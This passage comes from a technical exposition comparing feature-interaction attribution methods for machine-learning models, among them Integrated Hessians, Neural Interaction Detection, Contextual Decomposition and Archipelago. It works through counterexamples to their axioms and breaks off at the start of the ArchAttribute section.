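The formulas are easiest to judge on a monomial, a product of powers of the features. With baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a share a/(a+b) of x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, in proportion to its exponent. Applying the method again multiplies by a second share, so IH divides the output as follows:

- a²/(a+b)² to the main effect of feature 1
- b²/(a+b)² to the main effect of feature 2
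- 2ab/(a+b)² to the pair, counting both matrix entries.

These are the outcome probabilities for two random draws, with replacement, from the product's a + b factors. The pair's share is the probability of drawing one factor of each kind.

For function A, x₁x₂, Integrated Hessians gives 1/2 to the pair and the other half to the main effects. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it gives about 2% to the pair and 98% to the main effect of feature 1, even though setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0. With the corrected wording of equal treatment, neither result violates any of the axioms that Janizek and colleagues list. Both results violate interaction distribution, the axiom behind STI, which would give everything to the pair.

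For function B, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, Integrated Hessians assigns 2c/9 to each pair and 1 + c/9 to each main effect. In general, the main effects together receive 1/m of a product of m different features. This share is largest, at half, for a product of two features, which is the only kind of interaction that an order-2 explanation can represent exactly.

Raising the order helps only partly. At order 3 (three draws), the pair in x₁x₂ gets 3/4. The triple in x₁x₂x₃ gets only 2/9, although the explanation now includes a score for it.

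The shortfall comes from the weight on t. For functions without squared variables, IH averages the same derivative along the diagonal as SII, STI and Faith-Shap, but its weight for a pair, −2t ln t, integrates to 1/2 instead of 1. So IH also violates Fujimoto and colleagues' axiom that a pure interaction of size 1 between two features should give the pair a score of 1.

Doubling the pair scores wouldn't correct this in general, because the share depends on the exponents. In x₁⁹x₂ + 0.4x₃x₄ with every input equal to 1, the first interaction contributes 1 and the second 0.4. IH gives the first pair 0.18 and the second 0.2, so the weaker interaction ranks higher.

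A pair never gets more than half of a single monomial, since 2ab/(a+b)² is largest when a = b. Sums of monomials with opposite signs can behave differently. Consider x₁x₂ − k·x₁²x₂ at (1,1), which is still a pure interaction because the output is 0 whenever either feature is 0:

| k | Output | Main effect of feature 1 | Main effect of feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
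| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 1.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

With k = 0.9 the pair gets the whole output. With k = 1.125 it gets nothing, although the function consists entirely of an interaction between the two features. The mixed derivative, 1 − 2kx₁, changes sign along the line, and the positive and negative parts of its weighted average cancel. Self-completeness holds here, since both main effects equal the Integrated Gradients scores, but it doesn't prevent this cancellation. SII, STI and Faith-Shap can't miss an interaction this way in a two-feature model, because a pair has only one context there.

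IH scores also depend on how a feature is encoded. Suppose a model prices square plots of land as x₁²x₂, where x₁ is the length of a side and x₂ is the price per square metre. IH assigns the pair 4/9 of the price. If the data listed the area instead, the same prediction would be a product of two features, and the pair would get 1/2. Scores computed from v would stay the same.

### Synergy functions

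*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proposed a common framework for methods that use v and those that use gradients. The synergy function of a set S is the Möbius coefficient a(S) as a function of the input x, with the baseline fixed. One of the paper's examples is the model a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with baseline (0,0). The synergy of the empty set is the constant a, that of feature 1 is bx₁², that of feature 2 is c·sin x₂, and that of the pair is dx₁x₂².

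The synergy function of a feature set S is either zero everywhere or a pure interaction, which for continuous inputs means that it depends on exactly the features in S and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that every model can be written as a sum of such functions in exactly one way. They also proved that an explanation that may score sets of every size must report the synergies if it satisfies four axioms. The first two are completeness and the null-feature axiom. The third is a weak form of linearity, under which adding a function for which S scores 0 leaves the score of S unchanged. The fourth, the baseline test for interactions, requires S to score 0 if the output stays constant when the features in S vary and the rest stay at baseline.

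The proof is by induction on the size of the set. Let f_S be the model with all features outside S held at baseline. The difference f − f_S is constant when only the features in S vary, so S scores 0 in it and has the same score in f as in f_S. For a single feature i, every other set scores 0 in f_{i} by the null-feature axiom, so i gets the entire change by completeness. For a larger S, the scores of all its proper subsets are already known, so completeness determines the score of S.

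This argument does not use symmetry. Shapley needed symmetry to divide a joint effect among single features, but here each joint effect is assigned to its own set of features. The argument relies mainly on the baseline test, which IH violates. The function x₁x₂ stays at 0 when only feature 1 varies, yet IH gives feature 1 a main effect of 1/4. The test makes sense only if the baseline represents absence. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no such baseline, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable.

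An explanation of limited order has no terms for synergies above that order, and methods differ in which lower-order terms they assign them to. The Shapley value and STI divide each synergy as they divide the matching Möbius coefficient. Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to itself, divides a synergy of m features by giving 1/m² to each main effect and 2/m² to each pair.

### Why monomials determine gradient-based methods

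IH has no such rule for whole synergies. It divides x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ differently, although both are synergy functions of the same pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore work with smaller units, monomials in the differences xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

They prove that a linear method is completely determined by its scores for monomials if it also meets a continuity condition, which requires its scores for the Taylor polynomials of f around the baseline to converge to its scores for f. This follows because a Taylor polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so linearity gives its scores, and continuity extends them to f. Choosing a gradient-based interaction method for smooth models therefore amounts to choosing how to divide a monomial.

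The theorem as stated covers too many functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply it to all analytic functions and assume that each function's Taylor series converges to it over the whole input range. This is false for the sigmoid, a common activation function that they list as an example. Its Taylor series around 0 diverges for inputs beyond π. For a single sigmoid with baseline 0 and input 5, the Integrated Gradients score is about 0.49, but the scores for the Taylor polynomials diverge. So Integrated Gradients itself fails the continuity condition as written.

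A different kind of approximation repairs the argument. For any function with continuous second derivatives, there is a sequence of polynomials whose values and first two derivatives converge uniformly to those of the function. Integrated Gradients and IH are both continuous under this kind of convergence, so their scores for monomials determine their scores for every such function.

The main practical use of the framework is in designing alternatives to IH. Augmented IH, in its order-2 form, gives every single feature and every pair its own synergy in full, and applies IH only to what is left. Sum of Powers, like STI, keeps every part of a larger interaction out of the main effects. At order 2, it gives a pair {i, j} inside a monomial of n ≥ 3 features the share

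(mᵢ + mⱼ) / [(n − 1) · M],

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the exponents of the two features and M is the sum of all the exponents. For x₁²x₂x₃ the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} get 3/8 each and {2,3} gets 1/4, while STI would give each pair 1/3.

The table gives the order-2 scores for the four test functions, with each main effect first and each pair second.

| Function | IH | Augmented IH | Sum of Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
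| A: product | 1/4; 1/2 | 0; 1 | 0; 1 |
| B: linear plus c·x₁x₂x₃ | 1 + c/9; 2c/9 | 1 + c/9; 2c/9 | 1; c/3 |
| C: exclusive-or | 1/2; −1 | 1; −2 | 1; −2 |
| D: majority | 5/18; 1/18 | −2/9; 5/9 | 0; 1/3 |

None of these functions contains a squared variable, so IH gives the same results as Recursive Shapley on all of them, and Sum of Powers gives the same results as STI. Augmented IH corrects A and C, but it gives each voter in the majority function a main effect of −2/9, although no voter ever lowers the output. This happens because it assigns each pair synergy of 1 entirely to its pair but spreads the three-way synergy of −2 over pairs and single features. Original IH also spreads the pair synergies, which makes each voter's main effect positive.

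Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each new method is the only linear and continuous one with its particular rule for monomials. But by their general theorem, the same is true of any rule that defines a continuous method, so this uniqueness is not a reason to prefer a particular rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They suggest methods like STI and Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of one chosen size, and recursive methods for giving weight to interactions of all sizes up to k.

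### The case for keeping the main effects

Defenders of IH can reply that it measures something different. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢⱼ as explaining the importance of feature i in terms of the value of feature j. In x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 the score x₁x₂/2, which depends equally on both inputs, so half of that score is due to feature 1's own value and half to feature 2's. On this reading, the 1/4 in Γ₁₁ is the part of feature 1's importance that comes from its own value, not the amount feature 1 would add alone.

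This reply is sound, and the row sums support it, since each row splits up a feature's Integrated Gradients score, which a user may already have. But Janizek and colleagues also describe Γᵢⱼ as what the pair adds to the output, and Γᵢᵢ as the main effect that remains after subtracting all interactions. A user who reads the matrix that way would conclude that each feature in x₁x₂ has an effect on its own.

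No method can guarantee zero main effects for a pure interaction, rows that sum to the Integrated Gradients scores, and symmetry (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ) all at once. For example, x₁²x₂ is a pure interaction, and its Integrated Gradients scores at (1,1) are 2/3 and 1/3. If both main effects are zero and each row sums to its Integrated Gradients score, then Γ₁₂ must be 2/3 and Γ₂₁ must be 1/3, so the matrix is not symmetric.

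IH does not keep the main effects at zero. Augmented IH does not keep the row sums equal to the Integrated Gradients scores, because it splits the pair's score equally, which makes both rows sum to 1/2. Sum of Powers starts from two unequal scores, here 2/3 and 1/3, whose rows match Integrated Gradients, but then adds them into one score for the pair. Someone who wants to know why a word received its Integrated Gradients score has good reason to use IH, but its main effects are misleading for someone who wants to know which effects need two words together.

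### Uniqueness results for path methods

IH inherits its properties from Integrated Gradients, so the case for IH depends partly on the case for Integrated Gradients. The original uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients had two steps. It claimed that certain axioms allow only path methods, which add up the slopes along some path from baseline to input, and that symmetry then singles out the straight path. The counterexamples affect both steps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a corrected version in their 2025 journal paper on Integrated Gradients.

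The corrected first step adds non-decreasing positivity, an axiom under which no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never move a feature back towards its baseline. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over the d! paths that switch on one feature at a time. These axioms therefore don't determine which paths to use.

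The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal inputs and equal baselines. One of the counterexamples moves feature i along

x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²).

If two features change by the same amount between the baseline and the input, they also change equally at every step along the path, so the method treats them equally whenever the axiom applies. If they change by different amounts, the path is curved. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0,0) and input (1, 1/2), this path gives scores of 2/5 and 1/10, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/4 each.

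Affine scale invariance excludes such paths. It requires the scores to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. For the features that differ between the baseline and the input, rescaling can turn every baseline value into 0 and every input value into 1. Symmetry then forces the path onto the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight line from the baseline to the input. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms.

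The other three characterizations don't assume a single path in advance:

- **Proportionality:** if the baseline is 0 and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each score must be proportional to its input. The other axioms in this set are linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45.
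- **Symmetric monotonicity:** if the slope of one model in feature i is never greater than the slope of another model in feature j, the score per unit of change must not be greater either. The other axioms are linearity, completeness and the null-feature axiom.
- **Monomials:** each feature's share of a monomial must be proportional to its exponent, and the method must meet the Taylor continuity condition.

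Symmetric monotonicity seems the most persuasive of these, because it compares slopes without stating how to divide any particular function. The monomial rule simply specifies the result that Integrated Gradients gives for each monomial, and the theorem also has the same problem with the sigmoid. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Perhaps an investor's payout should depend only on the money invested, but a model's inputs are rarely interchangeable in this way.

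None of these theorems makes IH unique among interaction methods. Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues concerns the number of sample points needed to approximate IH, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as a uniqueness result in their July 2026 survey. For a one-layer network with the softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU, the theorem bounds the number of points by a multiple of dβ²/ε, where β controls how sharply the activation bends and ε is the permitted error.

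The axioms that Janizek and colleagues list don't uniquely determine IH. We can multiply every off-diagonal entry of the IH matrix by the same constant λ and adjust the main effects so that each row still sums to its feature's Integrated Gradients score. The new method is still linear, complete, self-complete, symmetric and implementation invariant, and it still satisfies interaction sensitivity. With λ = 2, x₁x₂ gets a pair score of 1 and main effects of 0, as interaction distribution requires. Setting λ = 0 gives every pair in every model a score of 0.

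The same survey describes order-2 STI as an approximation of IH that samples sets of features. More samples would not make STI converge to IH, since STI gives the pair in x₁x₂ a score of 1 and IH gives it 1/2. Recursive Shapley is the closest counterpart of IH among methods based on v.

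## Methods that miss real interactions or report false ones

Integrated Hessians averages second derivatives along the line from the baseline to the input. The input Hessian takes them only at the input, just as the gradient at the input is used to score single features. It is linear and depends only on the function the model computes, but it violates completeness. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0,0), the matrix entries add up to 2 at every input, while the output differs from its baseline value by 1 at (1,1) and by 3 at (3,1).

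Janizek and colleagues show a worse failure of the input Hessian on a neural network that represents exclusive-or. The network's output is flat around all four possible inputs, so every entry of the input Hessian is 0 there. IH, by contrast, gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 at (1,1) and each of the pair's two matrix entries −5.48. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ also computes exclusive-or at those four inputs, but its H₁₂ is −2 everywhere. The input Hessian therefore depends on how a model behaves immediately around an input, even if no real input ever falls there.

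Completeness fails at (1,0), where the output is higher than at the baseline but every entry is 0. At (1,1), the output equals the baseline output, so the zeros there satisfy completeness, but they miss the interaction.

### ReLU networks and the softplus replacement

Saturation affects some inputs of some networks, but ReLU causes the same problem almost everywhere. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its input Hessian is zero inside each linear piece and undefined on the boundaries between pieces, whatever interactions the network has learned.

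IH has the same problem if software computes the second derivatives at sample points along the line. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with baseline (−1,−1) and input (1,1), the output rises from 0 to 2 when both features change but stays at 0 when only one does. The sample points almost never land on the bend at x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the pair scores 0. The main effects are 0.31 each, which leaves most of the output unexplained.

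Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)).

The softplus exponent is printed as −βz in both the journal version and the preprint. That function approximates ReLU(−z), so implementing it as printed would flip the sign of every unit's input. With the correct sign, softplus differs from ReLU by at most (ln 2)/β, or about 0.07 at β = 10. Its second derivative is a bump centred on ReLU's bend at z = 0, with height β/4 and area 1. As β grows, the bump becomes narrower and taller but its area stays the same, so the bend can still contribute to an integral along the line.

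Replacing ReLU with softplus requires no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that it barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. It does little to fix the input Hessian, which is still evaluated at only one point. For softplus₁₀(x₁ + x₂), H₁₂ is 2.5 where x₁ + x₂ = 0 but about 0.00000002 at (1,1).

The replacement also weakens one of IH's own guarantees. The functions ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and 10·ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂) are identical, but replacing ReLU with softplus₁₀ turns the second into softplus₁(x₁ + x₂), which bends much more gradually. IH then gives the two networks different scores for the change from (−1,−1) to (1,1):

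| Network | Each main effect | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂), derivatives at sample points | 0.31 | 0 | 0.61 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂), softplus with β = 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10·ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂), softplus with β = 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 2 |

IH scores depend only on the function a network computes, but two ReLU networks that compute the same function may compute different ones after smoothing. Increasing β shrinks this difference but narrows the bumps in the second derivative, so the integral needs more sample points.

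*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) still uses the input Hessian, but only to find groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers. It scores the groups with a separate path-based method because saturation makes the Hessian underestimate interactions. Detection can still miss an interaction if saturation has shrunk its Hessian entry to zero. The method also keeps only entries above a positive threshold, usually 0.5, so it discards every negative interaction, including the −2 in the exclusive-or polynomial.

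Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns, and they use another smooth substitute for ReLU. As printed, however, its formula jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0. They also claim that their group scores are linear and never negative. Linearity requires the scores for −f to be the negatives of the scores for f, so both properties can hold only if every score is 0. The method takes absolute values of slopes, so its scores are not linear.

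### Averaging second derivatives over the data

A second derivative at one input says little about the model as a whole. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, wanted a single score per pair for the whole dataset, with a measure of uncertainty, for uses such as finding interacting genes. They considered three ways to combine the input Hessians of many data points:

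- **Expected Absolute Hessian:** take the absolute value at each point, then average.
- **Absolute Expected Hessian:** average the signed values, then take the absolute value.
- **Group Expected Hessian (GEH):** divide the data into M clusters, calculate the Absolute Expected Hessian in each, and average the results weighted by cluster size.

Whether a method takes the absolute value before or after averaging matters when an interaction changes sign. For example, the mixed derivative of x₁²x₂ is 2x₁. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, this derivative averages to 0, so the Absolute Expected Hessian misses the interaction. The Expected Absolute Hessian averages the absolute values and gives 1. GEH also gives 1 if it uses two clusters that separate negative from positive values of x₁.

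Taking absolute values first can instead produce false interactions. In a smooth trained network, the second derivatives are rarely exactly zero, even for features that don't interact in the data, and taking absolute values prevents this noise from cancelling. Cui and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the target values of three datasets 500 times each, so that any interaction found was false. The table shows how often each score reported an interaction.

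| Dataset | Absolute Expected Hessian | GEH | Expected Absolute Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Cui and colleagues call GEH's rates approximately correct, although the intended rate was 5% and the rate for California housing is almost double that. The errors come partly from the test itself. It reports an interaction when an interval of two standard deviations around the average score excludes 0, but an average of absolute values is positive even for pure noise. Using more clusters makes the score steadier without bringing it closer to 0, so the lower end of the interval moves away from 0.

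The absolute values also make GEH non-linear. Completeness hardly applies, because GEH does not explain any single prediction. More seriously, GEH misses the same interactions that the input Hessian misses. In a ReLU network, or at the four inputs of the saturated exclusive-or network, every term in the average is 0, however the data are clustered.

Cui and colleagues also state that GEH's error is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes this as an advantage over methods that infer interactions from weights, but expresses doubt that current techniques can train Bayesian networks accurately enough.

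The guarantee can't hold for every number of clusters. Suppose the true function is 0 and the network computes ε·sin(x₁/ε)·sin(x₂/ε). Its error never exceeds ε and its slope never exceeds 1, but its mixed derivative reaches 1/ε. With one data point per cluster, GEH can therefore get worse as the prediction error shrinks. Large clusters are safer. If the data fill a rectangle evenly, the average mixed derivative is the discrete derivative between the rectangle's corners divided by its area, and a prediction error of ε changes this average by at most 4ε divided by the area.

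GEH's formulas need only second derivatives, so they work for any smooth network, although Janizek and colleagues describe the method as limited to Bayesian neural networks. These networks learn a probability distribution over their weights, which GEH uses to compute uncertainty intervals.

### Reading interactions from a network's weights

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, needs no derivatives and no inputs. It starts from the fact that two features can interact only if both feed into some common hidden unit. For each unit s in the first hidden layer, it takes the smaller of the absolute weights from features i and j, multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output, and adds up the results:

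ω(i, j) = Σ over s of zₛ · min(|Wₛᵢ|, |Wₛⱼ|).

The influence zₛ comes from multiplying the absolute weights along each path from unit s to the output and summing over the paths. It is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit.

Two results support using the minimum. In the paper's best quadratic fit to a single unit ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂) on the square from −1 to 1, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is three quarters of the smaller weight, times a factor between 0.8 and 1. On ten synthetic functions, the minimum also ranked more true interactions ahead of false ones than five other averages did.

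The trouble starts when units are combined. For any z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a network can compute x₁ + x₂ as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

Each of the two units has weights of size 1 from both features and an influence of 1, so NID gives the pair a score of 2. Another network can compute the same sum with one feature per unit, as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Every unit then has a zero weight from one feature, so the score is 0.

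The two networks compute the same function but get different scores, which violates implementation invariance. Janizek and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that scores could otherwise reflect unimportant details of a network's structure. The score of 2 is also wrong, since x₁ and x₂ do not interact in their sum.

NID can make the opposite error because it looks only at the first layer. If inputs are 0 or 1, the two networks in the lower half of this table both compute function A, the pure interaction x₁x₂.

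| Network | Discrete derivative, (0,0) to (1,1) | NID score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1) | 1 | 0 |

In the last network, the features are combined only in the second layer, but NID searches for interactions only in the first. The NID paper justifies this restriction by speed and good experimental results, and leaves intermediate layers to future work.

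The paper's appendix gives the ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) example, with the reply that two sets of trained weights are very unlikely to match exactly. But the false score doesn't require an exact match. The network ReLU(1.01x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) differs from x₁ + x₂ by at most 1% of |x₁|, and its NID score is still 2.

The paper's experiments also contain false interactions of this kind. On two of the ten synthetic functions, an ordinary network represented main effects in shared hidden units, and NID reported them as interactions. To correct this, the paper added a small separate network for each feature to capture the main effects during training. The probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one then rose from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function and from 0.79 to 0.85 on the other.

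On a third function, the same remedy of adding single-feature networks lowered NID's score from 0.98 to 0.70. The function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which a sum of three single-variable curves can approximate fairly well. The single-feature networks therefore fitted much of a real interaction, leaving little for NID to detect. The remedy reduces one kind of error but does not restore implementation invariance.

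Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes neither the function nor the NID score. Smoothed IH is sensitive to this kind of rescaling, as the 0.69 and 0.41 above show.

NID is also known to report false interactions among three or more features. For example, the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ contains three pairwise interactions and no three-way one. NID ranks the pairs well when it scores only pairs, but its search for larger groups often reports such linked pairs as a single three-way interaction.

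*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures interaction strength with persistent homology, which describes how a structure's connectedness changes as a threshold varies. The method still depends on the network's connections, which differ between the two networks for x₁ + x₂, so it doesn't guarantee implementation invariance either. Tsang, who led the work on NID, later co-developed ArchDetect, which satisfies the axiom because it uses only the model's outputs.

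### Splitting each activation in two

Contextual Decomposition (CD) also looks inside the network, but it explains individual predictions. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The user chooses a phrase, and CD splits every internal value into a contribution from the phrase alone and a remainder. The phrase's contribution to the output is its score. To measure the interaction in "not bad", Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of the whole phrase.

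An LSTM multiplies internal values, so the split produces cross-terms. CD assigns a product of two phrase terms to the phrase, and a product of a phrase term and an outside term to the remainder. For non-linear functions such as tanh, it averages each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms could be added, as the Shapley value does. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the result is only approximate and that there is a further error in how CD divides credit between the phrase and the phrase's interactions with other words.

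*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended CD to other networks. At a ReLU unit, CD takes ReLU(phrase part) as the new phrase part and assigns the rest of the output to the remainder. In a linear layer, it applies the weights to the two parts separately. The bias, a constant that the layer adds, belongs to neither part, so CD divides it between them in proportion to their absolute sizes.

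For example, the additive model x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1 has a bias of 1. At the input (1,1,1), the group {1} contributes 1 and the remaining features contribute −1 + 1 = 0, so the group gets the whole bias and scores 2. The group {2} contributes −1 and the remaining features contribute 2, so the group gets a third of the bias and scores −2/3. The group {1,2} contributes 0, so it gets none of the bias and scores 0.

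Another network could compute x₁ + 1, −x₂ and x₃ in separate units and then add them. All of the bias then goes to feature 1.

| CD score | Bias in a shared unit | Bias in feature 1's unit |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | −2/3 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction of 1 and 2 | −4/3 | 0 |

The networks compute the same function, which has no interactions, but in one of them CD reports an interaction larger than any single feature's effect. This supports Janizek and colleagues' statement that CD violates implementation invariance because of how it splits the bias. CD does keep a weaker guarantee they mention, that a feature whose value is 0 has no interactions.

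This problem does not arise in a ReLU network with no biases or max-pooling layers, because the phrase part at every layer is exactly what the network would compute with all other features set to 0. CD's interaction for a pair of features is therefore the pair's discrete derivative in the empty context, which satisfies implementation invariance.

Singh and colleagues introduced the proportional split to improve CD. They had first extended the LSTM rules more directly, but the result performed poorly on deep image networks, so they changed how CD handled biases and ReLU. Giving the whole bias to the phrase part at every layer would restore implementation invariance in networks without max-pooling. But the phrase's score would then equal v(S) with a baseline of 0, which can be computed without looking inside the network.

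CD can still be informative on real networks. Murdoch and colleagues applied it to negations in film reviews, and its interaction scores clearly separated positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", from negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". The two groups overlapped more when scored by deleting words. A user can learn from such a pattern across many phrases, but a single non-zero CD score doesn't prove that two features interact.

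### Measuring changes in another method's scores

Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) score a pair of features by how much one feature's attribution changes when the other's value changes, so their properties depend largely on the underlying attribution method. If that method satisfies linearity and implementation invariance, DFIM does too.

On the saturated exclusive-or network, whether DFIM finds the interaction depends on the attribution method. With the gradient at the input, feature 1's attribution is 0 at both (1,1) and (1,0), so DFIM finds no interaction. With Integrated Gradients, feature 1 scores 0 at (1,1), but at (1,0) it receives the network's full output because it is the only feature that differs from the baseline. Turning feature 2 on therefore lowers feature 1's score by that amount, and DFIM finds the negative interaction.

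Cui and colleagues describe DFIM as using the Hessian. That description fits the gradient version, because a small change in a gradient is approximately a second derivative times the step size. Using Integrated Gradients instead avoids the saturation problem but doesn't make DFIM symmetric, as the x₁²x₂ example showed. Janizek and colleagues add that DFIM suits only features with few possible values, such as the four letters of DNA, because it tries every value of the paired features.

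### An interaction that Integrated Hessians misses

Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that a method will detect an interaction. For example, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,−2), ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 0 at the baseline, 1 if only feature 1 changes, 0 if only feature 2 changes, and 0 if both change. The discrete derivative is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 because changing feature 2 prevents the increase of 1 that changing feature 1 alone would cause.

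The straight line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (t, −2t), where x₁ + x₂ = −t. The ReLU is off along this line after the baseline, so the output is constant and every slope is 0. Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0, and IH gives 0 to both main effects and to the pair. These scores satisfy completeness because the output at the input equals the output at the baseline.

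Softplus helps only to the extent that it misrepresents the original network. Its bump is centred on x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the line begins, and part of the bump extends along the line. A larger β makes the approximation to ReLU more accurate and the interaction harder to see:

| β | IH score for the pair, both entries together |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.46 |
| 100 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | −0.02 |
| limit as β grows | 0 |

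IH fails here for the same reason that the input Hessian fails on exclusive-or. Both methods evaluate derivatives where the function is flat, although the function changes elsewhere between the baseline and the input. IH detects the exclusive-or interaction because it evaluates derivatives along a line instead of at one point, but a line can also miss the region where two features interact.

Methods based on v do find this interaction. The Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all give the pair −1. But these methods can miss interactions that occur only inside the region. For example, the function x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂ is 0 at all four combinations of 0 and 1, so they give the pair 0 at (1,1). IH gives it 1/18, because the function is positive along the line between the baseline and the input.

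## Attributing to groups of features: the Archipelago dispute

All the pair scores so far measure non-additivity, the gap between a pair's joint effect and the sum of the two features' separate effects. Tsang and colleagues accept non-additivity as a way to detect interactions, but object to using it as an attribution. They think an attribution should give the size and direction of the interacting features' combined effect on the prediction. They criticise the Shapley-Taylor index (STI) and Integrated Hessians (IH) for using one number for both purposes. Their framework, Archipelago, separates the two tasks. ArchDetect finds groups of interacting features, and ArchAttribute gives each group a score.

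STI and ArchAttribute give different attributions for the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. With baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), either feature alone produces 1 and both together produce 3. STI assigns 1 to each main effect and 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 to the pair. ArchAttribute assigns the full 3 to the set {1,2}, with no separate main effects.

### ArchDetect

For a pair i, j in a context T, ArchDetect computes the squared discrete derivative

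ω(T) = [(v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i) − v(T∪j) + v(T)) / (hᵢhⱼ)]²,

where hᵢ = |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|. Tsang and colleagues set hᵢ and hⱼ to 1 for text and images. In a table of measurements, the division makes the ranking depend on units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides every score that involves it by 10,000.

A thorough search would average ω over all 2^(d−2) contexts. ArchDetect averages only two, the empty context and the one in which every other feature is present. With 20 features, it needs 422 model outputs instead of more than a million. The full context catches interactions among many features of the input. If a classifier outputs "cat" only when an ear, a nose and fur are all present, the ear and nose have a discrete derivative of 0 in the empty context but 1 in the full context, where the fur is present. Squaring the derivatives prevents them from cancelling across the two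 contexts, but it violates linearity.

To justify ignoring the other contexts, Tsang and colleagues assume that no mixture of input and baseline values causes an interaction among more than three features. They argue that a blank token is meaningless and so shouldn't interact with real words. A function that breaks this assumption is

x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄),

where features 1 and 2 together produce 1 unless feature 3 or 4 is present. With baseline all zeros and input all ones, ArchDetect finds the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} but none of the four pairs that link them. ArchAttribute then gives {1,2} a score of 1 and {3,4} a score of 0, although the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

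The assumption also isn't quite enough for correct detection. The function x₁x₂(x₃ + x₄) − x₃x₄(x₁ + x₂) has no four-way interaction, so it meets the assumption. But the discrete derivative of features 1 and 3 is x₂ − x₄, which is 0 in both of ArchDetect's contexts. The derivatives for the other three pairs that link {1,2} to {3,4} are also 0 in both contexts, so ArchDetect again splits the features into those two groups.

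After scoring the pairs, ArchDetect merges those that share a feature until no feature belongs to two sets. In x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} become {1,2,3}, even though features 1 and 2 don't interact. Each feature that interacts with no other forms its own set.

In a trained network, nearly every pair of features interacts slightly, so merging all the pairs would usually leave one set containing the whole input. Tsang and colleagues therefore merge only the strongest pairs in their illustrations, usually three for a sentence and five for an image. This makes the explanations readable, but the sets still interact with one another.

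### ArchAttribute

ArchAttribute scores a set I by adding its features to the baseline:

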